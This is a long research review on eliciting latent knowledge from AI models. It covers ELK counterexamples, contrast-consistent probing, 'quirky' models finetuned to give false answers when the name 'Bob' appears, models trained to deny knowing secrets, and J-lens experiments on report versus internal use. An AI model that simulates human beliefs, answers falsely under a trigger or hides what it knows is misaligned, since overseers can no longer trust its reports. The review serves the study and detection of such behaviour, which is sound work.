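In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better training methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several proposals tried to force the reporter to use the predictor's own estimate. The counterexamples to these proposals are also imagined cases, and some need more pessimistic assumptions than others.

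The original report considers penalising a reporter for all the computation behind the states it reads. This is meant to favour a translator, which can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, over a simulator, which needs the predicted footage, the last thing the predictor computes. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator needs the later prediction of whether the camera will show the rip. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

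Designers could limit which activations the reporter reads. If the reporter may choose its activations for each scene, the same counterexample applies, because predicting what people will believe may take fewer activations than translating what the predictor knows. Designers could instead fix the activations for each question in advance, but this fails if the predictor stores facts in a running list, where a fact's position depends on what the predictor detected earlier. A probe trained at one layer and one token position has the same weakness. Hiding a random part of the state does not help if a reporter that simulates people needs less of the state than one that translates the predictor's knowledge.

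Another model could compress the predictor's state into a summary that is enough to answer questions but not to reconstruct the footage. This is meant to prevent a reporter given only the summary from simulating a person watching the footage. But the compressor could run that simulation itself and store only the person's resulting beliefs. Such a summary could be smaller than one that records what the predictor knows, since it would leave out everything a person would not understand. The Alignment Research Center is unsure whether a compressor could do this with a reasonable amount of computation, but says the proposal makes it harder for a reporter to answer by simulating a person.

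**Demanding continuity.** Designers could penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly between scenes for which the predictor's states are similar. Suppose the thief's screen goes up in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the camera. A translator's answers hardly change, while a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see. But the penalty would also count against an accurate translator when similar states describe very different scenes. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" changes the state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

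Designers could use the reporter to define interventions. They would find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give a different answer, rerun the later computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. Changing the predictor's actual estimate of the diamond's location should have sensible consequences. In the counterexample, the reporter monitors one fixed part of the state and simulates a person as long as that part is normal. If someone has altered that part, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction and simulates a person imagining the changed situation. The smallest change that produces a different answer is then a change to the monitored part, and all the answers look sensible. This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found in patching experiments.

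Another proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that a translator for a simple predictor needs only small updates as the predictor improves. According to the Alignment Research Center, this could fail when the predictor develops a new way of representing the world, because adding a simulator of human belief about the new part might be easier than learning to translate it. The reporter would then translate some facts and simulate human belief about others. A real network could likewise share representations for some questions and use separate copies for others.

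### Reading out knowledge without human labels

If human labels are what make a simulator attractive, one response is to avoid using them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question they wrote one text that answers yes, $x^+$, and one that answers no, $x^-$. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". They then trained a probe to give each text a probability $p$ of being true by minimising

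$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, so it penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. The averages exclude a sixth model because it had already trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered only part of the information in the models' internal representations.

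In the experiment closest to the vault problem, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model knew more than its answers showed, but Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so it may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than imitating errors. CCS also held up only in UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the prompt. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

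Consistency is weak evidence that a probe has found the model's estimate rather than a person's. A person's beliefs are usually consistent too, since anyone who thinks the diamond is in the vault will deny that it is missing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions. If $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, both terms of the loss are zero.

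The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, CCS predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's real sentiment poorly, although the activations still contained information about both. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, which would include a human simulator.

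Later work has improved the methods more than it has solved this problem. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, solve for the probe exactly instead of training it. This removes CCS's dependence on a random starting point, but the method still looks for contrast-consistent directions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, their method reached 80%, about the same as with correct labels. People scored 60%, and their labels gave worse results than the model's own. Human labels can therefore hide an ability that the model has. But when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance,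 because nothing in the model linked quality to the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind alongside training on easy labelled cases, the basic strategy in the vault example. When they added to each maths problem a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. When they asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, all the methods except one family of combined probes followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels.

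### Models trained to answer wrongly

Inserting an opinion into a prompt does not make the model itself give a false report. So Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a fixed wrong rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so for 23 + 45 he accepts 78 and rejects 68. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

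They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates having reliable labels only for easy cases in which the model is truthful. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

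Probes trained on Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data, the use its inventors intended. It was also sensitive to prompt wording. On the model Mistral 7B, varying the prompt templates reduced the share it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

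Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without examples of them. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged later cases that departed from the usual pattern. This detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It was less accurate on datasets where finetuning had barely changed the model's answers, so it was probably not just recognising Bob's name.

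These results bear on the fourth premise. In Alice's contexts the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to track either one, much as a reporter could learn to translate or to simulate. When tested on Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Training can therefore find the truthful solution even when the labels don't require it. But the alternative to the correct answer in these tests was the model's output, rather than what a person would believe, as in the vault example.

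The probes also do not show that a quirky model uses the correct answer in Bob's contexts. In the addition task, the model may need the true sum to work out Bob's false answer. But in a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's rule only checks for words such as "not" and "never". The best method still recovered 86% of the gap there, so a model can represent the correct answer even when Bob's answer does not depend on it.

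Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, come closer to a case of knowing without reporting. They trained three families of models to act on a fact but deny knowing it when asked. One family hid the user's gender, as did the models of Cooney and colleagues. The most effective way to recover these secrets was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to its activations.

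All these models differ from a naturally arising human simulator in ways that probably make the truth easier to find. The quirky models began as ordinary language models that could already represent the answers, and most of the finetuning changed their weights only slightly. Finetuning all the weights reduced the best method's share from 76% to 69% on the models compared. The questions were about cities, sums and reviews, which human concepts fit well, so ontology mismatch played no part. Researchers also chose the false rule and used a name in the prompt to mark where it applied, whereas a natural simulator would give false answers only where people were mistaken, without such a marker. In that situation, a probe trained on people's labels would itself be a reporter and could learn to predict what people believe.

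## The view that one representation serves both reasoning and report

The vault argument shows how a trained reporter could fail to use what a model knows, but it gives little evidence about how existing language models produce their answers. The most detailed evidence that these models report from the same representations they reason with is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. The team first found directions that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested whether the model also uses them when it reasons silently. This method needs no human labels, so it avoids the risk of training a probe that predicts what people believe. Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

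### The Jacobian lens

To find these directions, the team asks which words a model would become more likely to say if one of its activations changed slightly. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to it changes the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position $t'$:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

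The matrix on the right is called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian computed on one prompt depends heavily on what that prompt asks. Strengthening a direction for "spider" might make the model more likely to say "8" if the question is about legs, and more likely to say "spider" in many other contexts. To isolate the general tendency, the team averages over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

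$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

where $p$ labels the prompt.

Suppose that strengthening the direction by one unit raises the score of "spider" by 1 in 400 of 1,000 prompts and the score of "8" by 3 in only 10 of them. The average effects are 0.4 and 0.03, so the direction is mainly associated with "spider".

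The last step applies the model's own conversion from vectors to words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

This method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. For each word $w$, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$ is its lens vector $v_w$, and the word's score depends mainly on $v_w \cdot h_\ell$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last.

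In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, offers an explanation for why effects on output should reveal what a model is using internally. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" that later computations may or may not need. Because many of them might use "basketball", it is efficient to keep the concept in one consistent direction that they can all read. Some of those computations output the word, so an average effect on output can find the direction. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives because it only approximates this working memory.

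### The J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of enough lens vectors could probably reproduce any activation. The team therefore allows only a few at a time. The J-space is the set of all points of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_{w_i}, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

with $k$ usually no more than 25, roughly the number of lens vectors active at once. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is everything else. The component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. The lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they switch to the next word of output, so the team concentrates on the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through.

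Each lens vector corresponds to a single token, so many concepts that span several tokens have no vector of their own. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and Nanda notes that a model that splits numbers into digits has no single token for twenty-two. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to remove this limit. Until such methods are reliable, a concept's absence from the J-space is weak evidence that the model cannot report it.

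A word's presence in the readout also differs from its presence in the J-space. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared a concept's rank in the readout with its coefficient in the sum above. The correlation was 0.24, and the coefficient was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a concept makes up much of the J-space component.

### Changing what the model reports

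In the simplest experiment, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Just before Sonnet 4.5 answers, "Soccer" appears strongly in the lens, and the model then says "Soccer". To test whether the lens vector affects the answer, the team exchanges it for the one for "Rugby". They find the amounts $a$ of $v_{\text{soccer}}$ and $b$ of $v_{\text{rugby}}$ whose combination best fits the activation, and exchange the two amounts:

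$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - (a - b)\,v_{\text{soccer}} + (a - b)\,v_{\text{rugby}}$$

If $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, for example, the patch subtracts $4v_{\text{soccer}}$, adds $4v_{\text{rugby}}$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With this patch at every token position, the model answers "Rugby".

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, considers the alternative that the J-space merely records a decision made elsewhere, and compares it to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Editing the J-space changed the model's answer, which rules out a passive record. But a lens vector for "Rugby" is constructed to make the model more likely to say "Rugby", so adding it might produce the word directly even if the model normally got its answer from somewhere else.

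An experiment with injected thoughts makes this explanation less likely. Researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added a lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" throughout the user's message, and asked what the model detected. The model named the concept in most trials. The word appeared only at the point in the reply where the model named the thought, so the vector was not simply forcing the word out. Reporting seems to depend partly on a small group of attention heads that copy lens vectors from one position to another. Turning off the 1% of heads that were best at this copying reduced the rate of reporting the concept from 54% to 9%, while turning off random heads did not lower it.

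The team also tested whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. To get a concept vector without using the lens, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space component, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping along it brought the target word into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure lens vectors.

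These swaps all had the same magnitude, which favours the J-space component. That component has 6.5% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and equalising the lengths makes it nearly four times stronger relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect at a given strength rather than its normal contribution. However, the injection experiment gave a similar result when each part was injected at its most effective strength, and the remainder produced few reports even at strengths several times larger.

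The remainder's small effect might depend on the J-space, if later layers detect the concept and write it there. To test this, the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, at every position and layer. This reduced the remainder's effect to zero in the swap experiment and nearly to zero in the injection experiment.

### Changing an unspoken step

The lens is linked to report partly by construction, so the evidence from silent reasoning matters more. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must work out that the animal is a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, with substitutes chosen at random from the same category, the swap made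 the substitute's answer the most likely one on 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "spider" for "ant" started to work about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the vector for "ant" already contained a little of "6", so that the swap changed the answer without changing any intermediate step, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

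The worry is more serious for prompts such as "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Nanda notes that France and Paris might share a general direction for Frenchness, which the model could combine with a direction for capital cities without working out the country first. When Nanda's team repeated the two-step test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the replication does not show that Qwen reasons through that step. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris.

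Other examples are harder to explain this way. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 plans to end the next line with "fight" and writes "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changes the ending to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changes too. In another case, the prompt lists past choices between A and B and states whether the last one made the model happy or sad. The lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reverses the model's choice. Since "switch" can lead to either letter depending on the previous choice, its lens vector probably does not simply contain the answer. Nanda found this example especially convincing. However, attempts to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results on Qwen failed, possibly because of experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities.

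The most direct comparison with report used 90 two-step prompts. For each one, the team averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same unspoken concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They again split the resulting direction into two parts, a J-space component with roughly 10–15% of the variance and a remainder, and then swapped each part.

| What the team swapped | Report: new word in the top five | Two-step reasoning: new answer ranked first |
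|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

In both tasks, a small part of the representation has most of the effect, and the rest has little effect unless it can change the J-space. If reasoning and speech used different formats, a component selected for its average effect on speech should have had no special importance for reasoning. These results are therefore good evidence that both use a common format.

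Clamping holds the original concept in place in the J-space. If the remainder encodes "France" while the J-space still encodes "China", the low success rate shows that the J-space has more influence on the output when the two conflict. The remainder may still contribute when they agree.

Removing the J-space has the broad effects this view predicts. At each position, the team removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. Over a wide enough range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly changed performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. Other tasks in the same paper, such as breaking lines at the right width, use information without going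 through the J-space, which is evidence for separate copies.

### One format or one stored state

Reasoning and report can use a common format without sharing a representation in the strict sense, which requires both to depend on one internal state. A network could hold several copies of a concept in the same format at different positions or layers, just as several documents can be in the same language.

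Anthropic's case for a single representation rests mainly on another swap. The team used prompts asking for France's capital, language or continent, and made the same swap in each, exchanging the lens vectors for France and China. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the swap's strength. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as it was for numbers.

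Anthropic argues that if each type of question had its own copy of the country, a single edit could not have changed more than one answer. But the team made the edit at every token position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed every copy in the format it targeted. Where the swap worked, the result rules out copies in different formats for different questions, but it does not show that there is only one copy.

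Editing one position at a time could help to settle this. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that an intermediate state or country was readable both at a city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often than swapping it at the end. The same concept can thus be readable at two positions while the answer depends more on one of them. Similarly, Mazaheri found that three components in Qwen3.6-27B changed the lens readout by nearly the same amount but differed 7.4-fold in their effect on the answer.

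### Other models

The fullest replication, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), repeated eleven kinds of experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. Swapping the concept the model was about to name brought the new one into its top five outputs on 69% of trials. The two-step swap succeeded on 52%, even though the model answered only 63% of those prompts correctly without any intervention. Swaps like the one from France to China succeeded on 42% of trials, close to the 40% in the original study. But Qwen never reported an injected thought, and no injected concept ranked higher than 173rd among its possible outputs. So redirecting a concept that a model is already using seems easier to reproduce than making it report a new one.

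Scale does not explain that failure. Ouro-2.6B, which is a tenth of the size and runs its layers four times, gave the injected concept as its most likely output on 31% of trials. Ouro's training required readable output after each pass through its layers, and Wang and Reid think this explains the difference.

They also argue that the lens cannot detect information that a model is holding but not using, because the lens is built from effects on output. This seems too strong. The averaged matrix is fixed after fitting, so it can reveal an unused concept if the concept lies along a direction that often affected output on the prompts used to compute the average. When the Anthropic team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens although it played no part in the text. The lens does miss information in directions that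 rarely affected output on those prompts.

In an independent test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model from OpenAI, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium version. It was also worse at predicting words up to five places further on, a task closer to its purpose. The test used at most 150 text sequences to compute the average, but Nanda reports that even ten prompts work well on larger models, so too little data is probably not the main reason for the poor results. The test did not include searching for unspoken intermediate steps or swapping concepts. The results are a reason to doubt that the lens works on every model, but they provide little evidence about whether larger models share representations between reasoning and report.

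Content outside the J-space challenges the single-representation view more directly. Pranav Viswanath split concept vectors in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B into parts inside and outside the J-space and injected each part separately. When asked, the model denied noticing the part outside the J-space, even though injecting it raised the log-probability of the concept's word by up to 21, a more than billionfold increase in probability. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, named the hidden concept almost every time. These results fit the claim that the J-space controls what a model reports about its own state, but they also show that content outside the J-space can strongly affect which words the model tends to produce.

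The result depends on where one draws the boundary. Viswanath kept the directions with the largest average effect on output, whereas Anthropic chose a few lens vectors for each concept. With 2,000 directions inside the boundary, the model named the inner part on 80% of trials and the outer part on none. With 200, in a test on 16 concepts, it named the outer part about half the time and never the inner part. Viswanath chose the larger number after comparing several, and concludes that the J-space has no sharp edge.

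In at least one task, a model's decision depends almost entirely on what lies outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped parts of an internal state and measured how often the model accepted a conclusion. Swapping the J-space component left the acceptance rate at 45–47%, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole state. The result held with 5 to 200 lens vectors. Dividing the state a different way left both parts with large effects, so the clean separation is specific to the J-lens, but the decision still did not need the J-space component.

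The J-space may also lack the structure that some reasoning requires. A list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show which role each played, since it is the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. The Anthropic team left open whether the model represents roles in the J-space. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested this on three open models and found that interventions in the J-space had no effect on how the models assigned roles. On two of the three, steering along the same directions did change what the models said about roles. For roles, then, the part of the network that the lens reads seems to affect what the model reports without affecting how it assigns them.

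## The view that knowing and reporting use separate copies

If a model keeps separate copies of a fact for knowing and reporting, changing the reporting copy should change what the model says about the fact but not how it uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments with this result, one on the language of a passage and the other on the length of a line. Other researchers have looked for separate copies of a model's confidence by comparing how sure the model says it is with internal signals of whether it will be right.

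### Naming a language and writing in it

The Anthropic team took eight short prose passages, each in a language that is obvious from the text although the text never names it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks about each passage and swapped the J-space vector for the true language with the vector for another one, at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage with French swapped in, the results were:

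| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

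Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four questions on essentially every trial and had little effect on the last two tasks. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the model still detected the change of language after the swap, even though the sentence inserted into the Spanish passage was French and the swap had made the J-space label for the surrounding text French too.

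The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The label was therefore present while the model continued the passage, but the continuation did not depend on it.

If there are two copies, one serves reports and inferences, and the other serves fluent writing. The division is not simply between report and use, because choosing an author uses the passage's language without stating it, yet the choice changed along with the report. The Anthropic team calls tasks like fluent writing automatic, and suggests that automatic tasks could be defined as those that do not need the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The team acknowledges that it cannot yet predict whether a new task will be automatic.

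A more serious problem is that the experiment swapped activations at the question but not in the passage. A model continuing a Spanish text can still attend directly to the original activations at the Spanish words. The experiment shows that the continuation does not depend on the label at the question, but the label and the continuation could both depend on a shared earlier representation at the passage's tokens.

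### Breaking a line and stating its length

The line-breaking experiment avoids this problem because the team made the swap at every token position. They showed the model eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. In one task the model continued the passage, which requires breaking the line in the right place. In another it stated the number of characters in a line, and in a third it gave only the first letter of that number.

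For one passage, the model normally answered "46" to the second task and "F" to the third. The team swapped the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. The model then answered "65" and "S" but still broke the line in the same place. An exact swap would have given 66, so the team controlled the stated number only approximately. The other passages gave similar results.

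Unlike the language label, the count was in the J-space only when the task required it. No number words appeared in the lens while the model continued the text. They appeared at twenty positions when the question was about the count. They appeared at more positions when the question was about the first letter, although the model never output a number in that task.

The failure of the swap is also less informative because number words are absent, and exchanging two amounts that are both near zero changes almost nothing. The line-breaking result therefore shows that the model can break lines without a number word in its J-space, but not that it ignores a false count placed there. To test that, researchers would have to add a strong vector for "sixty-five" while the model continues the text.

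The earlier line-breaking study helps explain how a model can track a count without representing the number word. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count along a curve in activation space. The activation moves along this curve as the line gets longer, so similar counts have similar activations. Individual features respond to particular stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate the distance to the edge of the line. The model arranges its estimates along perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it should continue. Interventions confirmed that these representations affect the line breaks.

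The two studies together suggest that a network may hold the same count both as a curve, which is well suited to measuring distances, and as a set of word directions, which is well suited to producing an answer. This is an inference, because the studies used different models and nobody has confirmed it in a single network.

The Anthropic team cautions that the lens may miss some representations of numbers. In its test of whether one swap could redirect several kinds of question, swapping countries at normal strength gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping numbers did so in none of 48. The team suggests that the model may either compute with small numbers outside the J-space or have a working representation of numbers that does not line up with the vectors for number words. In the second case, the count could be part of the model's workspace during line breaking, in a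 form the lens cannot detect.

This caveat weakens the claim that line breaking bypasses the workspace. It weakens the claim that there are two representations much less, because a count that the number-word vectors miss would still differ from the count that controls the answer. The lens also detected the count in the same passages when the model had to state it, so it can detect line lengths. And the language experiment does not depend on numbers.

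### Whether one copy comes from the other

When someone asks for the length of a line, the network may produce the count in the J-space by translating the count it uses to break lines, or by working out a second count from the text. The experiments so far are compatible with both.

If the network translates the first count into a number word, the two representations form a chain. A change or error in the original count would affect both the line break and the answer, so the count would be a shared representation by the definition used here. A change to the number word, or an error in translation, would affect only the answer, so the number word would be a separate copy. The two views would then describe different stages of the same process.

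Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions. The sequences might help distinguish these cases. If one made a model break a line too late and also understate the line's length by the same amount, the two counts would probably have a common origin. If it affected only the line break, the model would probably be counting separately for each task.

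The Anthropic team also found that the J-space and the rest of the activation can change independently. They told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and gave similar instructions for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each. They measured how strongly the lens showed the imagined property, and trained a probe for the real property with its J-space component removed. The instruction usually raised the lens measure by several standard deviations but changed the probe's reading by no more than about one, whereas real examples of the property changed it by three to six. The reverse also occurred: a sentence that really was in the past tense changed the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, even though the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

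This is good evidence that the two are separate states, but weaker evidence that one copy can become wrong while the other stays right. The model was told to imagine something, so "Python" in the J-space could accurately represent that rather than misrepresent the code's language.

In another case, removing part of the J-space impaired the use of a concept but spared the report of it. The team wrote 63 sentences that each implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe. Removing the vector for France from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by saying "France". Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task.

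The model seems to need an early representation of France to avoid saying "France", but not to name the country. The network may restore the concept in later layers from information outside the J-space, in time to name it but too late to suppress it. So even two states in the same verbal format can have different effects at different depths. Most of the team's experiments swap a concept across all the workspace layers at once, which cannot distinguish these states.

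### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

An even simpler test seems to be comparing a model's stated confidence, such as 90%, with a probe's estimate of how likely the model is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear model trained on activations predicted whether an answer was correct, while the language model's written confidence gave almost no information about it. Miao and Ungar interpret a similar gap as a failure to read out something the model already knows.

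The researchers studied three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt, which didn't mention confidence, they asked the model to solve a problem. In another, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to solve it. They used activations from the first prompt to predict the model's accuracy, measured as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts, and activations from the second to predict its stated confidence.

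In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance in new data (a test $R^2$ of 0.55), and the confidence probe explained 85%. But the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably has separate subspaces for how likely it is to be correct and how confident it says it is.

They also used matched activations to find ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. The average angle between the two subspaces was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, close to the 79.1 degrees expected by chance. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its original $R^2$ after they removed all ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% after they removed the ten confidence directions. The low cosine is therefore unlikely to have resulted from choosing only one direction for each quantity.

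The result depends on how one estimates the directions. Miao and Ungar also estimated them using differences in means. When they prompted the model only for its confidence, the cosine rose to +0.26 at layer 21, an angle of about 75 degrees. When they prompted it to rate its confidence and also solve the problem, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15, an angle of about 129 degrees.

Such a large change is hard to reconcile with two stores that lie along fixed directions. The comparison with the original probes is also confounded, because those probes came from two different prompts, while each pair of mean differences came from one. The change from below 0.04 to +0.26 could be due to the method, the prompt or both. Only the change from +0.26 to −0.63 keeps the method constant, and it shows that the prompt has a large effect.

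Miao and Ungar call this last change the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for a sign of confidence. But they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The model may have been preparing to reason, or the activations may have differed because one prompt ended with the word "Confidence:" and the other with instructions for formatting the answer. Testing for an effect of the reasoning itself would require activations from later in the response.

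A low cosine between the directions for correctness and stated confidence is not distinctive evidence of a separate copy for reporting, because correctness directions for different tasks can also be nearly perpendicular to each other. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed directions that separate right from wrong answers on three sets of questions, covering science reasoning, school biology and common misconceptions. In two of the three small models they compared, every pair of directions had a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. They conclude that models represent correctness separately for different kinds of task, but the point about stated confidence holds even if that conclusion is wrong.

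### Two copies or two quantities

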